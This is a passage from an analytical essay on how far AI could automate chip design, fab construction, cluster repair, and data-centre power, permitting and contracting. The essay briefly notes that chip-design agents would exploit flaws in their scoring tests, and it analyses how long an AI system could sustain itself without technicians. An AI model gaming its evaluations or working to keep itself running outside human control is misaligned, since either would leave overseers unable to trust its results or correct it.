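How much this matters depends on what kind of progress someone is claiming. A loop that makes training more efficient, or improves coding and mathematics, can probably run for a long time on existing text and automatic checks. But Anthropic's threshold concerns overall AI capabilities, many of which are much harder to test. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* counts an occupation as covered if at least one of its tasks has five or more benchmark prompts. By that standard, its collection of 29 benchmarks covers 29 of 36 computing and mathematical occupations but only 12 of 89 healthcare practitioner occupations.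 For many of the other 77, someone would have to decide what good work looks like before an automated laboratory could show that its models were getting better at it.

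## Designing chips and building chip factories

A computer can check much of the work in chip design, an advantage the field shares with coding and mathematics. Software can simulate a circuit and estimate its size, speed and power consumption before anyone makes it. The design is only a set of files until the company sends the finished layout to a factory, a step called *tape-out*. Machines then have to print the circuits onto silicon, and engineers have to test the chips that come back. Tape-out is therefore the natural place to mark the end of purely cognitive work.

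### The steps before tape-out

Architects first decide what the chip should be good at and how much of its area to give to arithmetic, memory and communication. Engineers then write circuit code, known as RTL (register-transfer level), which specifies what the chip does at every tick of its clock. Other engineers verify that the code behaves as intended. Software converts the code into logic gates, and a layout team arranges the gates and the wires between them. The order isn't strict, because engineers may have to revise the circuit code if the layout turns out too slow.

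*Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) puts the cost of bringing a leading-edge chip design to market at well over $400 million. The work takes hundreds of engineers 18 to 36 months, and verification often accounts for more than half the spending. A software company can fix a bug by releasing an update, but a chip company has to pay for new masks, the patterned plates that a factory uses to print circuits. A set for TSMC's N2 process costs an estimated $30 million or more (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, *Design Conductor 2.0*, 2026).

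Companies choose a chip's architecture partly by guessing what AI models will look like when the chip is ready. AMD, which designs GPUs (the type of processor that does most AI computing), says OpenAI gives it early information about where models are heading, which helped shape its MI400 generation and is now influencing the MI500. AMD also said in July 2026 that engineers from the two companies work side by side and that OpenAI's Codex helps write the software that runs on the chips. There is much better evidence that AI can improve the circuits themselves.

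### Jalapeño and AMD's flagship GPU

OpenAI calls its first chip, Jalapeño, a blank-slate design for running language models. *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models*, published by OpenAI on November 18, 2026, describes how its models improved the chip's circuits. According to 凤凰网, from early 2025 the models proposed new arithmetic circuits for the vector and matrix units, which do the chip's calculations. 凤凰网 reports that one new multiplier took up about 15% less area and finished in one clock cycle instead of two, and that a new adder saved about as much area and was no slower.

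OpenAI estimates that the changes together reduced the area of logic gates by about 13% in the vector unit and 10% in the matrix unit. Engineers confirmed the improvements while testing manufactured chips. Such tests can show that the new circuits work, but the percentages presumably come from comparing design files, since OpenAI had no reason to manufacture a second Jalapeño with the old circuits. The percentages cover only the gates in those units, so the whole chip shrank by a smaller percentage.

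The chip as a whole did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as the comparison systems on three public models, according to OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026). Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, report that on several leading open models it beat every Nvidia, AMD and Google chip they had been able to test. But much of that lead must come from designing the chip for a single job, and nobody knows how well a version designed without AI would have done.

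OpenAI says AI helped the team get from initial design to tape-out in nine months. Shan and colleagues count about 16 months from the hiring of the first team members in mid-2024. Both figures can be right because they start at different points. By the second count, tape-out came in autumn 2025, and OpenAI plans to start using the chip in its data centres by the end of 2026. On that schedule, the steps after tape-out will have taken more than a year, longer than the design. Even if AI had made the design instant, the whole project would have gone less than twice as fast. OpenAI saves some time by overlapping chip generations, and its second chip is already well advanced.

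OpenAI's models rewrote the circuit code for important blocks of AMD's flagship GPU, which AMD's engineers had already optimised heavily. Chip designers judge such changes by power, performance and area (PPA), and the best of the new blocks improved by 14%. OpenAI says the work achieved about a year's normal progress in under five months. AMD put some of the changes into a design it recently sent for manufacturing and saved others for later versions. The gains for blocks of AMD's next flagship CPU were single-digit percentages.

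The 14% describes a design, since OpenAI gave no measurements from finished AMD chips. It was also the best result for individual blocks, although the headline *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA* (Ferreira, 2026) suggests that the whole GPU improved by that much. If a block occupies a tenth of a chip and becomes 14% smaller, the chip becomes 1.4% smaller. Still, the result is stronger evidence than a similar gain on a student project would be, because specialists had already worked hard to improve these commercial circuits.

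### Agents that design whole processors

Producing a chip from a description is a broader job than improving a block. Krishna and colleagues work for Verkor, which sells an agent for this broader job. They gave the agent a 219-word specification for a simple processor, and twelve hours later it had a layout ready for tape-out. The agent wrote a proposal, reviewed it, wrote the circuit code, and compared the processor's behaviour with a trusted simulator. When the processor carried out instructions that it should have skipped after a jump, the agent traced the fault to the logic that discards them.

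The finished design ran at 1.48 GHz, short of the specified 1.6 GHz, and was roughly as fast as a low-end Intel laptop chip from 2011. Its layout followed academic design rules that no factory uses to make chips.

Two months later, a new version of the agent spent 80 hours designing an accelerator with 5,129 arithmetic units for part of a language model's work. Krishna and colleagues had told it not to handle errors. They also had too few servers to test the design properly. They could run all 36 layers of a small language model, but only with 64 tokens of text, and real users often supply thousands. A company about to spend tens of millions of dollars on manufacturing would need far more testing, which is usually the most expensive part of the job.

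Cui, Hermida-Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *From Seed to BLOOM*, started instead from a processor that researchers at Berkeley had developed for more than a decade. Their agents studied where the processor lost time, proposed changes, wrote the circuit code and merged the best designs. In less than a month, the agents made the processor 2.34 times as fast, with 85% more work done per clock cycle and a 27% faster clock. Its area also grew by 33%. The researchers checked the result on a standard set of programs totalling 30 trillion instructions.

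No person intervened while the agents worked, but the researchers had spent many months designing the system that organised them. The researchers kept the scoring software out of the agents' reach, because agents will exploit flaws in a test if they can. The speed estimate used the design rules of an old 130-nanometre process. Factories share the rules for advanced processes only under confidentiality agreements, so the researchers couldn't show them to the agents. AMD and OpenAI can negotiate access but a university usually can't, which may be one reason the most relevant results come from companies.

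Quick tests can also mislead. Itoh and Kadomoto (2026), in *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation*, had agents develop a processor under human supervision. One version did better than its predecessor in a short simulation but slowed down in a long run. They discovered this by loading the design onto an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. For one long test, using the FPGA was 9.6 times as fast as simulation, including the time to prepare the design. Physical hardware can therefore be useful well before tape-out, although an agent can operate an FPGA remotely once a person has connected it.

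Chip designers do much of their work in specialised software, and AI is moving into this software too. Uko (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Synopsys partner to build "GPT-Synopsys" for autonomous chip design* that OpenAI and Synopsys, a leading maker of such software, plan a model that will operate these tools. The partners say they aim to help engineers deliver more sophisticated chips faster, so they evidently expect to keep the engineers.

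### AlphaChip and the problem of checking results

Google's AlphaChip was the best-known earlier attempt to automate part of chip design. In 2021, Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues reported in *Nature* that this reinforcement learning system could arrange a chip's large blocks in under six hours, at least as well as human experts. Google used it for several generations of its AI chips.

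A group led by Andrew Kahng at the University of California, San Diego, tried to reproduce the method and found in 2023 that older techniques often did better. Google's researchers objected that the group had not first trained the system on other chips and had used far less computing power. *Nature* looked into the complaints and let the paper stand.

AlphaChip handled only one step of chip design, and the new agents do far more, so the dispute over AlphaChip is now mostly of historical interest. But outsiders had trouble settling it because they couldn't see Google's chip designs, and they can't see AMD's either. Berkeley's processor is open, so those results are much easier to check, though they matter less to the supply of AI chips.

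### The manufacturing process

A factory can't make a new kind of chip until process engineers have worked out the recipe, including the gases, temperatures and timings for each step. This work is research, but the experiments use up real silicon.

In 2023, Keren Kanarik and colleagues at Lam Research, which makes chip manufacturing equipment, compared engineers with algorithms in a simulated version of this work. Both had to find settings that would etch a deep, narrow hole, and every experiment had a price. The best engineer succeeded for $105,000. Algorithms working alone beat that cost less than 5% of the time, because they wasted money exploring settings that an engineer would have known to avoid. When the engineer made the early choices and an algorithm took over near the end, the cost fell by about half.

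The algorithms lacked the background knowledge that language models now have, so a similar contest today might have a different result. But the study used a simulation instead of a real factory, which is possible only for steps that people already understand well enough to model.

Physical experiments on chips are slow because a wafer, the silicon disc that a factory cuts into chips, typically takes about three months to pass through more than a thousand steps. Engineers can test a few steps separately in days and can try many variations at once. But if a problem shows up only in finished chips, and each attempt to fix it depends on the last, they get about four attempts a year. A cleverer AI could choose better experiments, but it would still have to wait as long for each wafer.

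### Building and equipping factories

A modern chip factory is already among the most automated workplaces. Overhead vehicles carry wafers between machines, while people mostly install and repair equipment and investigate why too many chips are failing, which requires physical work as well as knowledge.

Adding a chip factory takes years. John VerWey (2021), in *No Permits, No Fabs*, found that chip factories built between 1990 and 2020 took an average of 682 days from the start of construction to production. American ones built in the 2010s averaged 918 days. For comparison, Epoch AI finds that Chinese builders can finish an ordinary factory in as little as six to nine months.

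TSMC's first advanced factory in Arizona took longer than any of these averages. Construction began in 2021 and volume production in late 2024. TSMC already had the money, the manufacturing process and working factories to copy, but it postponed the opening because it couldn't find enough workers with experience installing the equipment. It brought in technicians from Taiwan.

Intel deals with this problem by copying a successful factory in minute detail, a policy it calls "Copy Exactly!". Engineers can't always tell which details matter, so they try to change none of them. For the same reason, Timothy B. Lee doubts that chip factories could be restarted from textbooks.

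Chip factories buy their equipment from a small number of suppliers. ASML is the only company that makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. Each machine has more than 100,000 parts, including mirrors from the German company Zeiss. A company that automated every TSMC factory would still depend on people at ASML and Zeiss to increase its output of advanced chips, and both suppliers would need more factories.

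### The industrial explosion

Robots might eventually do all this work, including building more robots. Forethought's *The industrial explosion* (2025) describes three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers. Each worker becomes about twice as productive, twice as many people do physical work because AI has taken over office jobs, and better organisation triples output. Together these changes raise physical output roughly tenfold within a few years, and then the gain levels off.

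In the second stage, robots replace the workers, and robot factories build more robots and more factories. Forethought estimates that this system could initially double about once a year with existing physical technology. In the third stage, machines that assemble things atom by atom copy themselves in days or weeks. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill later discuss the case for weekly doubling and why recursive self-improvement may be more plausible for physical industry than for software.

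A separate calculation supports the one-year figure for robot factories. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates that a fully automated economy could double in size about every year. The estimate uses standard American input–output tables, which record how much steel, electricity, machinery and other inputs each industry needs from the others. Binder assumes labour is free and calculates how quickly industry could produce another copy of everything it uses. In an interview with Forethought, Binder says the answer stays near a year even with conservative assumptions and heavy regulation.

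An example shows how the calculation works and why construction times matter. Suppose each dollar's worth of automated machinery produces new machinery at a rate of 69 cents a year, and robots reinvest all of it.

| Delay before new machinery starts work | Time for the total to double |
|---|---|
| None | 1 year |
| 1 year | 1.6 years |
| 2 years | 2 years |
| 3 years | 2.4 years |

With a two-year delay, close to the historical average for chip factories, the doubling time is two years instead of one. Robots could work around the clock and might build much faster than people. Binder also argues that a fast-growing economy would prefer cheap, disposable infrastructure. This makes sense because a building designed to last fifty years ties up materials that could have gone into several smaller ones. It is harder to see how a chip factory could be disposable, since a speck of dust can ruin a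 chip.

Past emergencies give a rough idea of how fast robot production could grow. Epoch AI finds that demand shocks such as mobilisation for the Second World War increased growth rates by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2 in the most comparable cases. For robots, that implies production would double about every 5 to 8 months for four-legged robots and every 10 to 16 months for more established types. Growth this fast would rely on human workers and existing suppliers. A country can double its output of robots by diverting parts and people from other industries, but a self-replicating economy couldn't keep doing that.

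Someone who shared Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is. That seems right. Binder starts from an economy in which labour is free, whereas Cotra and Lee disagree mostly about when, if ever, robots will be able to replace human hands. An input–output table can't answer that question or show that the robots' owners would choose to reinvest nearly everything they produce, although Binder argues that competition would make restraint unstable.

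He also argues that a scarcity of raw materials wouldn't be a hard barrier. But an average for the whole economy could hide a shortage of one essential product. Robots and the AI that controls them both need chips. If everything else could double in a year but chip factories took two, the growth of robots would eventually slow to the same rate as chip factories, unless engineers found ways to use fewer chips per robot.

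### What different claims require

OpenAI's results already support a modest version of the claim that AI can design chips. That claim does not cover building factories, but claims about the supply of computing power often depend on production as well as design.

| Claim | What AI must do | What people can still do |
|---|---|---|
| AI designed this chip | Everything from architecture to tape-out | Make and test it |
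| AI does all the research behind better chips | Design chips, develop manufacturing processes and improve equipment | Carry out experiments and run factories |
| Software will progress for a year without human researchers | Software research | Design and make chips, if the claim needs any new ones |
| The number of AI chips will keep doubling without human labour | Build, equip, supply and run factories | Nothing essential |

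AI can also increase the supply of computing power without new factories, by improving chip designs so that each wafer provides more computing. AMD's 14% gain is a useful guide to the size of this effect. Even if every such gain applied to a whole chip and went entirely into computing per wafer, five or six successive gains would be needed to match the effect of doubling the number of factories. AI might produce these gains much faster than anyone can build factories, but each would still reach users only after people had made the new chips.

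## Running and repairing training clusters

In a large cluster, some chips break every day. The usual baseline for how often is Meta's report on its Llama 3 models, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). During 54 days of pretraining its largest model on about 16,000 GPUs, Meta counted 466 interruptions. It had planned 47 of them, for jobs such as firmware upgrades, and the other 419 were unexpected, about one every three hours. Meta attributed roughly 78% of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. Yet more than 90% of the elapsed time went to useful training, and the run needed significant manual intervention only three times.

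(One detail in Meta's breakdown is inconsistent. It lists 148 interruptions from faulty GPUs as 30.1% of the total, but 148 is 35% of 419. The counts do add up to 419, so the percentage is probably the mistake.)

The "three times" covers only what people did to keep the run going. Automation handled the other interruptions, largely by restarting the job on working machines. Restarting the job doesn't repair a broken server, and the figure leaves out the work of the technicians who made those repairs.

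### How a run survives a broken machine

The GPUs in a training run usually work in lockstep. At each step, every GPU uses its share of the data to calculate how the model should change, and then the GPUs combine their results. If one GPU stops, the others wait, and a slow one can be nearly as bad. *The infrastructure powering IBM's Gen AI model development* (2024) describes a job on 768 GPUs that suddenly took almost three times as long per step because a power fault had made one of its 96 servers throttle.

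The first task in repairing a cluster is to find the faulty machine. Meta's software collects records from all the GPUs every 5 to 20 seconds and traces which ones are waiting for which until it finds the machine holding up the rest. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which Meta deliberately caused about 1,500 failures. The software identified the right server in 97.8% of cases.

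Some faults produce no error message. In silent data corruption, a chip gets a calculation wrong and carries on. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) cites Google's estimate that this happened every week or two while it trained Gemini. On a recent Meta job, engineers traced 37 interruptions from numerical errors to seven servers, and the investigations took several hours to several days.

ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, has automated part of the search for faulty machines. Its system divides the machines into groups and reruns a smaller version of the job on each group, then regroups them and does it again. The faulty machine is the one that was in a failing group both times. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 1.23% of failures in 19 very large jobs needed this procedure. Removing an obviously faulty machine fixed 33%, trying again fixed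 23%, and going back to an earlier version of the code fixed 9%.

Once the faulty machine is out, the job resumes from a *checkpoint*, a saved copy of the model and the other information that training needs. *FailBench* (2026) still describes this as the common approach. Saving too often wastes time, and saving too rarely means repeating a lot of work after each failure. IBM chooses the interval with Young's formula:

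time between checkpoints = √(2 × time to save × time between failures)

If saving takes five minutes and failures come every three hours, the best interval between saves is about 42 minutes. If failures come every 18 minutes, the best interval drops to about 13 minutes, and the run spends more than a quarter of its time saving. Companies have therefore made saving much faster. ByteDance copies the state of each machine into another machine's memory at every training step, which slows training by less than 0.9%.

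Salpekar and colleagues expect a cluster of 100,000 GPUs to suffer a failure every 18 minutes. Restarting all the GPUs takes about ten minutes, which would leave only eight minutes in every 18, or 44%, for useful training. They therefore divide the cluster into 10 to 20 replicas, each of which holds a complete copy of the model and trains on its own data. When a server fails, only its replica stops. After restarting, the replica copies the latest state from a healthy one and rejoins. In a test with 98,000 GPUs, this reduced the delay from ten minutes to three and raised useful training time to 80%. They ran this test only once, and checked the effect on model quality with only 256 GPUs.

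An interruption every 18 minutes looks pessimistic for a well-run cluster. On a job with 32,000 GPUs, Meta had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day. If each server holds eight GPUs, the same rate would interrupt a 100,000-GPU job every 50 minutes, and even the old method would then achieve 80%. The 18-minute figure fits an older rate of 6.5 much better. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) reports 6.5 failures per 1,000 servers a day on one Meta research cluster and 2.34 on another. On the first, the rate varied over a year from about 2.5 to 17.5.

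By the same calculation, the Llama 3 run had about 3.8 unexpected interruptions per 1,000 servers a day, so the rate on Meta's large training jobs has fallen by about 40% since then. The share of time spent on useful training has also improved: Meta reports 95–97% for the 32,000-GPU job, and ByteDance achieved up to 97% over three months on 9,600 GPUs.

### What software can't fix

Software can restart a server, stop using a damaged part or move the work elsewhere. The table, based mainly on IBM's account, shows what people still have to do.

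| Fault | What software can do | What needs hands |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system crash | Reboot the server | Usually nothing |
| Slow connection inside a server | Reset the device, which works at least 95% of the time at IBM | Work on the stubborn cases |
| Worn-out row of GPU memory | Switch to a spare row | Replacing the GPU if the spare rows run out |
| Failed memory module | Move the job to another server | Replacing the module, which IBM's staff can do fairly quickly |
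| Failed GPU board | Move the job to another server | Repair or replacement, in most cases by the manufacturer |
| Broken network cable or switch | Retry, then avoid the connection | Replacing the cable or switch |
| Failed pump or coolant leak | Slow down or switch off the servers | Repairing the cooling system |

Moving a job requires a spare server. IBM keeps about 10% of its servers in reserve. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes training a much smaller model on 60 servers, with four spares and hardware problems almost every week. ByteDance estimates from past failures how many machines are likely to fail together and keeps enough on standby to cover 99% of cases. All these reserves need refilling. A run can go for weeks without a technician touching anything it depends on, but only because technicians repaired the spares earlier.

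Even a reboot can take a long time if the cluster isn't set up to do it automatically. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) studied Delta, a University of Illinois system with 1,168 GPUs. One control fault took a server out of service for 23 hours, most likely because the operators first had to let other jobs on it finish. A memory error persisted for 17 days because no monitoring had triggered a reset. AI agents already monitor training runs, and they could also take over this kind of work without physical access to the machines.

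Technicians do more than swap GPUs. *Data Center Operations Technician*, a job advertisement from Duke Capital Partners, lists diagnosing and repairing servers, installing equipment in racks, replacing network gear, troubleshooting optical connections and coming in for emergencies. Cooling systems also need maintenance. They caused only two of the 678 interruptions in Meta's recent tally, but people maintain Meta's cooling systems, so that count is a poor guide to what would happen if they stopped.

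Hardware operations in Epoch AI's task list include two kinds of work that AI may take over years apart. Diagnosing a fault and moving the work to other machines can be done in software, but replacing a board is manual labour.

### Robots in data centres

Meta has been testing two-armed robots on network cables at its data centre in Altoona, Iowa, since June 2025. They are slower than people and work under supervision. TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026), which draws on WIRED's interviews with current and former Meta workers, describes other trials in which a robotic arm switches servers off and on and machines in Ohio take components out and push them firmly back in. One worker thought a successful cable-swapping system could eliminate up to 80% of the work in some roles.

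Meta uses robots at several sites to move heavy racks and track inventory. The inventory robots have trouble with corners and cables, and their greyscale cameras can't tell a green warning light from a red one. Meta has acknowledged internally that its robots aren't equipped for the intensive cabling in Nvidia's GB300 systems, a recent generation of AI hardware. It is starting programmes to train thousands of electrical, mechanical and plumbing workers a year, which suggests it doesn't expect robots to replace them soon.

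Google is interested in robots for moving racks, handling storage drives, and monitoring and repairing equipment, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Google tests robots for managing data center hard drives and equipment*. GPU racks are a particular target because they are much heavier than ordinary ones. But Helen Oleynikova, who runs Exclaim Robotics, told WIRED that the field had produced "a lot of pilots and demos, but no provable working solution".

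Meta's trials cover some of the easier repairs. A robot that can reseat a part or swap a cable would fix many faults, but none of the trials involves replacing a GPU board, and GPU board failures are a leading cause of server crashes at IBM.

### A cluster that nobody repairs

Suppose every technician leaves and AI systems run the cluster with software alone. They can reboot machines and move work between them, but a server that needs a new part stays out of service. If a fraction *p* of the working servers fails permanently each month, the share still usable after *n* months is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

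IBM's data give a reasonable value for *p*. Over two years, about 2% of its servers crashed each month on average because of clear hardware faults, and 5% did in the worst month. These faults need a technician or the manufacturer. The last row shows a harsher case, in which each of the 2.3 daily interruptions per 1,000 servers in Meta's 2026 figures permanently disables a different server.

| Assumption | After 1 month | After 6 months | After 1 year | After 5 years |
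|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM's average, 2% a month | 98% | 89% | 78% | 30% |
| IBM's worst, 5% a month | 95% | 74% | 54% | 5% |
| Every interruption at Meta disables a server | 93% | 66% | 43% | 1% |

The last row is certainly too pessimistic, since a reboot clears many interruptions and a few bad servers cause several each. It does agree with another published rate, though. *FFTrainer* (2025) gives 80,000 to 100,000 hours as the typical time between failures for a GPU. At that rate, if one failed GPU put a whole eight-GPU server out of use, 42–50% of the servers would still work after a year. But many GPU failures are also temporary, and software could keep using the other seven GPUs in some damaged servers.

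The first row may be too optimistic, because IBM's 2% leaves out faults that don't crash the server, such as a dead network port. IBM also used an older generation of GPUs. Something between the first two rows seems most likely, which would leave roughly 55–80% of the cluster working after a year.

With 10% of the servers in reserve, a training run could stay at full size for about five months at IBM's average rate, or two months at its worst. Smaller experiments would be affected less than the largest runs. In Meta's research clusters, more than 90% of jobs needed less than one server, though they used less than 10% of the GPU time.

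The calculation's biggest weakness is that it treats failures as independent. Thousands of servers can share a cooling system, a power supply or a network. Delta had eight system-wide outages in 855 days. Networks caused three, the file system two, maintenance two, and a tornado that disturbed the power supply one. GPU errors caused none. At that rate, an unattended cluster would have two or three unplanned outages a year. If any of them needed a person on site to fix it, the usable share could fall from 80% to zero within hours.

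### Six months of progress or an AI system that sustains itself

These figures allow a rough test of the claim that a software loop can leave technicians outside the boundary. In the small model of software progress, if doubling research doubles the speed of progress (λ = 1), that speed is proportional to the number of working chips. At IBM's average rate, progress would be 11% slower after six months than with every server working. The loss would reach 25%, the limit in Cotra's definition of full automation, after 14 months at that rate, or in less than six months at IBM's worst rate.

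A burst of software progress lasting a few months could continue without technicians, provided that nothing shared by the whole cluster broke down. The software gains could more than offset the lost hardware. If algorithms became three times as efficient in a year, as in Anthropic's illustrative figures, a cluster that had shrunk to 78% of its original size would end the year with 2.3 times its original effective compute. The true gain would be smaller, because a shrinking cluster can run fewer experiments.

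People who predict a software explosion usually assume that the number of chips stays constant, and few of them expect the technicians to leave. As the table shows, a stock of chips stays constant only if someone repairs it and someone else makes the spare parts, so the assumption includes a good deal of human work. The accumulable-input test leaves repairs outside the boundary, even over several years, because they only maintain the supply of compute. Repairs must be included, however, if the claim is that AI could carry on without people.

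An AI system that had to sustain itself would eventually run out of working machines. Of 100,000 GPUs, about 9,000 would still work after ten years at IBM's average failure rate, and about 200 at its worst. Half the servers would last nearly three years at the average rate, or a little over one year at the worst, and the system could use that time to learn to control repair robots. But the robots would already have to be there, along with spare boards, cables and pumps. The robots would also break down, and once the spares ran out, the system would have to make parts itself.

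## Data centre construction, power contracts, permits and signatures

Repairs maintain a laboratory's supply of compute, but expanding it eventually requires new data centres. People contribute both labour and authority to building one. *Labour* is work such as drawing plans, modelling pollution and negotiating leases. *Authority* is the legal power to approve or refuse a project, or to commit a company to it. A better AI system can take over more of the labour, but a legislature or some other body would have to grant it authority.

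### From an empty site in Texas to eight buildings

The first data centre in Stargate, OpenAI's building programme with Oracle and SoftBank, is in Abilene, Texas. The energy company Lancium chose the site in 2021, long before OpenAI was involved, for its nearby wind and solar power, local workforce and room to grow. The trade magazine Area Development reported that Lancium still had to finish negotiating with the city and county. The city annexed more than 800 acres, and both governments approved tax abatements in December 2021, according to *Lancium*, a site history in the industry directory Baxtel.

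Lancium leases part of the land to Crusoe, which builds the data centres. Crusoe (2024) announced a first phase of 200 megawatts (MW) that July. The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright negotiated the ground lease, and a second firm, Husch Blackwell, advised on local permits and the rules for selling power to the tenants. Oracle owns the chips, and OpenAI uses them.

| Step | What happened at Abilene | Labour that AI could do | Who has authority |
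|---|---|---|---|
| Site and land | Lancium chose the site in 2021 and later leased part of it to Crusoe | Comparing sites, drafting and negotiating leases | Landowner, city and county |
| Grid connection | A 200 MW substation opened in 2022 and a much larger one in March 2026 | Modelling the effect on the grid, designing substations | Utility and grid operator |
| Power supply | Crusoe combined grid power with a 360 MW gas plant | Forecasting demand, negotiating prices | Power suppliers and their regulators |
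| Air permits | Texas first approved the gas plant in August 2024 | Modelling emissions, completing forms | State regulator |
| Building permits | Developers filed plans and completion dates | Drawing plans and checking them against codes | Licensed engineers and local officials |
| Procurement | Crusoe ordered ten turbines in December 2024, and Oracle began delivering chips in June 2025 | Comparing suppliers, drafting orders | Whoever can bind the buyer and the seller |
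| Construction | Work began in May 2024 | Scheduling, tracking deliveries | Owner and contractors |
| Inspection and handover | The first building was running by late September 2025 | Preparing records, analysing test results | Inspectors and the tenant |

Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* uses satellite images, company statements and official filings to date the construction of the Stargate data centre in Abilene. The first building took 16 months from land clearing to full operation. Oracle had delivered six of the eight buildings by September 10, 2026, and Epoch AI estimates that the last two started running around November 1, which was 29 months after work began. At the sites covered in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, the time from the start of construction to one gigawatt (GW) of capacity ranges from 1 to 3.6 years.

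Epoch AI counts these durations from when land clearing or construction becomes visible, which makes them easy to misread. At Abilene, that leaves out nearly two and a half years after the tax deals, during which Lancium built the first substation. By March 2025, the campus had a 1.2 GW grid connection planned (insideHPC, *Crusoe Expands AI Data Center Campus in Abilene to 1.2 GW*, 2025), but the 1 GW substation was still under construction (Development Corporation of Abilene, *Expansion on the Lancium Clean Campus with Project Radiance*, 2025).

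Much of the remaining time goes on physical work, which would need robots to automate. Thousands of people worked around the clock on the first two buildings. Epoch AI assumes by default that after a building has a roof, crews need another 150 days to fit out the interior, install the racks and connect the network.

### Waiting for power

Crusoe built a gas plant because waiting for a grid connection can take longer than building the data centre. Between 2022 and 2024, the wait in Northern Virginia grew from two years to as much as seven, according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*. Ohio's biggest utility received so many connection requests that it stopped accepting them. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) reports that at least three of the seven US Stargate sites will have their own gas plants.

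Companies that buy their own power plants can also face long waits. The most efficient gas turbines had lead times of up to seven years, so Crusoe bought turbines derived from aircraft engines. Cleanview's *Stargate Abilene* finds that building the 360 MW plant took 13 months. The site went offline for days at a time in its first winter because of faults in its power and cooling equipment. Crusoe's chief executive put the cost of its data centres at $19.2 billion per gigawatt, including the gas plants but not the chips, compared with a typical $9–11 billion for an empty building on the grid. Amazon's grid-powered site for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, passed 1 GW in March 2026, when Abilene had a fifth as much by Cleanview's count.

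AI could help with almost every document in this process, but it can't make a utility accept a request. It might even make the queues longer, because applications would take less work to prepare. If every developer uses AI to apply for ten connections instead of one, then builds at the first site approved, the utility has ten times as many requests to study. The utility could offset this by using AI itself or charging more for each request.

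Public authority can shorten the wait too. In June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) told six regional grid operators to address how they connect large users such as data centres. The operators had to respond by August 17, according to Linklaters' *FERC Orders Data Center Integration Reforms*. American Action Forum's *FERC Data Center Orders Accelerate Grid Connection* estimates that an ordinary rule would have taken two to five years. (Most of Texas, including Abilene, is on a grid outside these six regions.)

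A grid connection also needs a contract that sets out who pays for new lines and power stations. Howland (2026), in *Microsoft, PowerHouse Hillwood dispute data center service agreements*, reports that Microsoft objected in August to agreements for data centres in Wisconsin, arguing that they failed to protect other customers. Even if two AI negotiators settled the terms in an afternoon, a regulator could still spend months hearing objections.

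### Air permits in six days and in 442

Texas approved Abilene's gas plant six days after Crusoe applied, according to Cleanview. The Texas news site Deceleration reports that the developer of a data centre near San Antonio applied for a permit for 519 MW of gas generators on December 23 and received it on January 14, 22 days later.

In Oklahoma, a construction permit for the Cross Timbers power plant took 442 days, from May 2025 to July 2026, only six weeks less than it took to construct Abilene's first building. The state classed the plant as a major source of pollution. Oklahoma DEQ's *Cross Timbers Power Plant* explains that the applicant for such a permit has to publish a notice in a local newspaper, and the public gets 30 days to ask for a meeting. Officials then check that the application is complete before they begin the technical review.

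The type of permit probably explains much of the difference. Abilene's first approval didn't go through the federal procedure for major new sources. Crusoe later applied under that procedure for more generators, which would emit up to 760 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. The Texas Commission on Environmental Quality's *Plain Language Summary for New Source Review (NSR) Initial Application* lists the application as pending.

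Abilene also needed a permit to operate the equipment, and the permit file shows how labour and authority mix. It includes a consultant's letter, Meszaros (2025), *Transfer of Ownership of Longhorn Data Center*, which uses the site's official name. Consultants filled in forms for ten turbines, 62 emergency generators and their fuel tanks. A state reviewer checked the forms against federal and state rules. He declined several requests to confirm in writing that particular rules didn't apply, because he considered the requests redundant. AI could probably do all this work now, and it might make fewer mistakes, since the application has a wrong digit in one of its own registration numbers.

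By July 15, 2025, the consultants had no substantive comments on the draft permit. But the site had changed owners in June, so the state wanted new forms and signatures. The change of name added seven weeks of correspondence, until the last paper copies arrived on September 2, though the signing itself can't have taken long. The new owner's general counsel delegated it to a director at Crusoe, who certified that the information was "true, accurate, and complete".

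### Contracts that software can make

US law already allows software to make contracts. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) is a model law that the District of Columbia and every state except New York have adopted. Section 14 covers "electronic agents", programs that act without a person reviewing each step. West Virginia's version (*Automated transaction*) lets two such programs form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions". This old definition is broad enough to include automatic reordering systems, and Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* concludes that it probably covers today's AI agents too.

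Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* treats UETA and the federal E-SIGN Act as the main framework for contracts made through AI agents. Under E-SIGN, which also applies in New York, a contract isn't invalid just because electronic agents helped to form it, as long as their actions are legally attributable to the party being bound. The AI itself is never a party, so if Crusoe's agent orders a turbine, Crusoe owes the money. An AI system that doesn't act for a company or person couldn't use these laws to buy anything.

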